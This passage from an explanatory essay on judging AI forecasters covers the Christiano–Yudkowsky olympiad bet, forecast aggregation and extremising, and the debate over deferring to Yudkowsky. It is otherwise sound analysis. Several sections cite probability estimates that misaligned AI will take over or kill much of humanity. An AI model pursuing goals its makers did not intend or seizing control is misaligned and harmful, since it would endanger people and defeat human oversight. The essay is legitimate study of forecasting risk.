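These odds apply to the two groups' views of AI progress between 2022 and 2025, not to their general forecasting skill, since the Forecasting Research Institute found the groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The four questions stand out because their results were surprising, so focusing on them introduces a selection effect.

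### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the olympiad

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, were debating how advanced AI would arrive, and looked for a nearer event on which they disagreed. They found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the odds. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also worked out in advance what each result would be worth:

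gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, or 1 bit for Yudkowsky

no gold: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.10, or about 1/8 of a bit for Christiano

AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result. An observer who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would now put 67% on Yudkowsky. An observer who had started at 10 to 1 against Yudkowsky would move from 9% to 17%.

Questions like this are a slow way to learn whom to trust. Even if 16% was exactly right, there would usually be no gold medal, and Christiano would gain a little. On average, each such question would favour Yudkowsky by only

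0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits

so it would take about twenty independent ones to produce a single bit.

Even doubling a forecaster's weight after one result may be too much. Christiano first wrote that someone who had weighted the two equally should give Yudkowsky double weight after a gold medal, as if each had bet credibility like money on a prediction market. A reader objected that a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, or 1.005 for Christiano if there was no gold. Using those factors means treating about 5% of the result as evidence about the two people's judgement. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote, because the forecasts reflected a few hours of thought by each of them rather than their whole views of AI.

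The ratio also depends on which statement an analyst uses. Christiano clarified on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had said "<4%" earlier in the conversation, before looking at past problems and medal thresholds. With that number, the ratio would favor Yudkowsky by at least two bits.

Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five problems out of six, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. If the difficulty had been spread differently, the same systems might have missed gold and Christiano would have won. Christiano had been more confident that AI would fail on the hardest problem, giving it a 4% chance of success, but Yudkowsky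 gave no number for that, so nobody can compare them on it.

Yudkowsky's forecast may not have been the extreme one. One commenter thought most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%, while Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would be closer to 8%. Another commenter said 30%, calling it "just an intuition", and did better than both Yudkowsky and Christiano. On a very similar question in the 2022 tournament, the domain experts gave 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Even Christiano's forecast was bold compared with the superforecasters', at about 3.5 times theirs.

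Yudkowsky and Christiano had tried to find better tests. Yudkowsky listed events that seemed more likely if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling within four years or someone spending $10 trillion on training one AI model. None of these questions was likely to be settled soon. After the gold medal, one reader admitted to losing track of what the original disagreement was about.

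Christiano did expect to learn something about AI itself. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. Each change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about two.

### Four policies

Someone who has several groups' forecasts and track records can defer to the most accurate group, take the median of all the forecasts, correct each group's forecast for its known bias, or ignore the forecasts and extrapolate the trend.

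Deferring to the best scorer has some support from the IARPA tournament, which, as Sarma and colleagues note, showed that keeping score can identify people who do much better than baselines. But part of any top score is luck:

expected skill = reliability × observed score

If reliability (the share of the variation in scores that lasts) is a quarter, someone who scores two standard deviations above average is probably only half a standard deviation better than average. Which group is best also depends on the subject, since the domain experts were closer on AI and the superforecasters on hydrogen. Metaculus used to publish a prediction that gave more weight to its stronger forecasters. By 2022, that prediction had barely beaten the ordinary crowd's, with an average log score of 0.438 against 0.426 on yes-or-no questions.

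An AI model may soon be the top-scoring forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) announced a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which should make the comparison between AI models and superforecasters less dependent on forecasts from 2024.

The median forecast has the best general record, and an observer can use it without choosing which group to trust. But it still contains any error that all the forecasters share, as it did on the AI benchmarks.

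Correcting the bias in the superforecasters' AI forecasts would have meant roughly tripling their odds. That changes their four probabilities to 24%, 19%, 43% and 7%, close to the experts' 21%, 25%, 44% and 9%. The table gives the average log score on the four outcomes, where higher is better.

| Forecast | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | −2.60 |
| Average of the two groups' probabilities | −1.94 |
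| Superforecasters, odds tripled | −1.67 |
| Domain experts | −1.55 |

Nobody could have known the factor of three in 2022, because it was worked out from the results. Tripling the odds also makes a forecast less accurate whenever the event doesn't happen. For a forecast of 9.7%, it improves accuracy on average only if such events happen more than about 16% of the time. On the tournament's climate questions, a correction towards faster progress would have made bad forecasts worse.

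Biases also change, as they did in Steinhardt's contests. In 2021 Hypermind's forecasters expected MATH scores to rise by 5.8 points in a year, but the scores rose by 43.4, or 7.5 times as much. The next year's gain was 19 points, which Steinhardt had slightly overestimated. Multiplying his forecast gain by 7.5 would have predicted a score far above 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the second year as another underestimate, which was true of Steinhardt's MMLU forecast but not of his MATH forecast. Sarma and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers stopped underestimating progress sooner than Hypermind's forecasters did.

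No real set of forecasts is perfectly calibrated, so an analyst can always find a correction that would have improved old forecasts. Correcting a group's new forecasts is therefore safest when the group has made the same error several times on the same kind of question. Even then, the correction should be smaller than the past error.

Trend extrapolation is hard to beat on measures with a few years of data, as the 2022 tournament showed. It fails when progress speeds up, and it can't be used on a new benchmark or a one-off event such as the first olympiad gold medal.

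For a benchmark with a clear history, the trend is the best starting point, and a forecaster who departs from it should have to explain why. If there is no trend, the median forecast of several informed groups is safer than the forecast of whoever was most accurate last time.

### When an average should be more extreme

An average of several forecasts stays too close to the estimate people started from when each person has separate evidence, but not when they all have the same evidence. Neyman gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, so the starting estimate for heads is one half. Two people each see one flip land heads, and both now give the next flip a two-thirds chance of heads. Two thirds is the right combined forecast if they saw the same flip, but it should be three quarters if they saw different flips, because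 there is twice as much evidence. Moving an average further from the starting estimate is called *extremising*.

How far to move a combined forecast depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) finds that extremising is likely to help when the best-informed person knows much less than the group does together, and extends the method from probabilities to quantities. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that, in its model, a small push towards 0% or 100% is more likely to improve a combined forecast than to harm it, unless all the forecasters have the same amount of information. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, by Jonathan Baron and colleagues, adds that random errors near 0% and 100% can only go one way, so they drag an average towards 50% and the push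 corrects for this. Medians, which most AI forecasting studies report, aren't affected.

AI forecasters mostly look at the same public benchmark scores and company announcements, so their forecasts share much of their evidence. That argues for moving their average forecast at most slightly closer to 0% or 100%. The research on this adjustment also generally assumes that individual forecasts are calibrated, which AI forecasts often haven't been.

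The direction of the push can be a problem too. Many accounts push probabilities away from 50%, but *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) argues for measuring from the probability that people would have given before seeing any specific evidence. In Phoenix, Arizona, it rains on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, even though it is closer to 50%. For an AI milestone, the choice can change the answer completely. Suppose a group's combined forecast is 5%, and an analyst doubles its distance from the starting point in log odds:

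from a starting point of 50%: 5% becomes 0.3%

from a starting point of 1%: 5% becomes 22%

Forecasters can estimate the chance of rain in Phoenix from a long record, but they have no such record for events like the first AI gold medal. An analyst who extremises an AI forecast therefore relies heavily on a guess about the starting probability.

The averaging method also matters. The usual alternative to averaging probabilities is averaging their log odds, which often does better on real data but gives great influence to anyone whose forecast is close to 0 or 1. If one person gives an event 20% and another gives it 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 10% and the log-odds average is 1.6%. The second person's greater influence is appropriate if they have really ruled something out, but not if they are just overconfident. Estimates of extinction risk are especially sensitive to this choice because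 some people's answers are hundreds of times higher than others'.

### Whether to defer to Yudkowsky

The best-known argument about whether to trust an extreme AI forecaster took place in June 2022. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, was almost certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky's estimates more than to those of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

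Garfinkel's evidence was a series of confident predictions by Yudkowsky. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement having a crucial insight and building an AI that rewrote itself and needed little computing power. Progress since then has required enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky's estimate in the early 2010s, about a 50% chance of catastrophe, rested on arguments with large gaps.

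Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said that a full review would reflect better on Yudkowsky. He later conceded that he should have explained how he chose them, and that he had not properly weighed them against the reasons for deferring to Yudkowsky, who had developed many of the early arguments about AI risk. He still held that a pioneer is not necessarily the best judge of an idea, because overconfidence can lead someone to adopt an idea early. People who first dismissed the idea and later took it seriously have at least shown that they can change their minds.

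Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people with cleaner records had never made big claims. He also worried about people who report what they believe after taking everyone else's opinion into account. If observers prefer these people for looking better calibrated, the observers end up deferring to people who are deferring to others, and original thinkers lose influence. The coin problem applies here too, because ten people who all adopted one person's opinion count as only one flip.

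Ngo proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then still giving him a good deal of weight. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the ideas behind his research and Ngo gives them 10%. Halving the 90% and giving the result 30% of the weight leads to

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% ≈ 20%

That differs from Ngo's own 10% by a factor of two, which Ngo considered small compared with the other uncertainties in funding AI safety research.

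Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, answered that the probabilities can matter far more than that. Work on preventing a pandemic that could end humanity matters in only one case in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, but it keeps more than half its value if the risk from AI is below 50%. Anyone dividing money between the two dangers therefore needs to know which number is closer to the truth. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand and became less sure of it during the exchange.

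Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, turned his position into a general method. An observer works out what each worldview implies they should do and looks for a compromise, instead of blending people's probabilities. But the observer still has to decide how much influence each worldview gets. Shah had pointed out that cutting one worldview's share from 50% to 30% redirects a fifth of the resources. A reader objected to giving each worldview a single overall weight, because most worldviews lead to strong predictions on only a few subjects.

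That objection fits the evidence on AI forecasters, whose accuracy about benchmarks is only a weak reason to adopt their views on politics or extinction. Garfinkel and Ngo were also partly answering different questions. An original thinker's record of good ideas is a reason to study their next idea carefully. Whether to accept their 99% probability depends on how often their very confident claims have come true, and Garfinkel's list is relevant to that, though it is one-sided. Yudkowsky's success in forecasting the olympiad result came three years after the exchange and adds at most one or two bits of evidence in his favor.

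### Specialist teams and open crowds

Similar questions arise when a small expert team disagrees with a large crowd. In 2022, thirteen members of Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no earlier AI catastrophe. Metaculus forecasts on AI catastrophe implied about 2% to 2.5%. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain a tenfold gap.

Lifland, a member of the team, thought the Metaculus figure deserved little weight. Metaculus rewarded people for answering many questions quickly, and Lifland guessed that fewer than a fifth of those forecasting AI there had done the equivalent of reading Carlsmith's long report on AI risk. Anyone could forecast on Metaculus, whereas Samotsvety chose its members for their forecasting results. The incentives are also odd on questions about whether the world will end, because nobody would gain or lose points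 if it did.

These are good reasons to expect more careful answers from the team, but the scores support that expectation less strongly. Samotsvety's own forecast for MATH was far too low, while the Metaculus crowd did well on the same benchmark a year later. Thirteen people who know one another may also share errors that a larger crowd would dilute. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, a larger group with a financial incentive, gave a chance of about 2% that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. For short-range questions that need technical reading, it seems reasonable to give a proven specialist team several times the weight of an open crowd. For a question about 2100, neither has a relevant record, and the size of the gap between forecasts mainly reflects how uncertain the answer is.

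### Judging an outlandish forecast

Someone who meets an outlandish forecast can work through it in the following order:

1. Restate the claim as an event with a date and a probability, and note what informed people currently say about it.
2. Collect the forecaster's earlier dated forecasts on the same subject, including the ones that failed.
3. For each, divide the forecaster's probability for what happened by the probability that a named rival or a simple trend would have given.
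4. Group the forecasts that share a cause, and count each group roughly once.
5. Multiply the results by the odds you would have given before looking at the record.
6. Apply the new weight only to the parts of the claim that resemble what the record tested.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 60% chance by 2028 and the consensus gives it 5%. An observer who starts at 1 to 4 on the forecaster's view would say 16%. The forecaster is famous for predicting a jump in benchmark scores, which is worth a likelihood ratio of 4. That alone would raise the observer's answer to about 33%. But a search also turns up three unrelated events that the forecaster gave 40% and the consensus 15%, and none of them happened. Each is worth 0.60 / 0.85, or about 0.7, so the whole record is worth

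4 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 1.4

The odds that the forecaster's view is right rise from 1:4 to about 1:3, and the observer's probability for the milestone rises from 16% to 19%.
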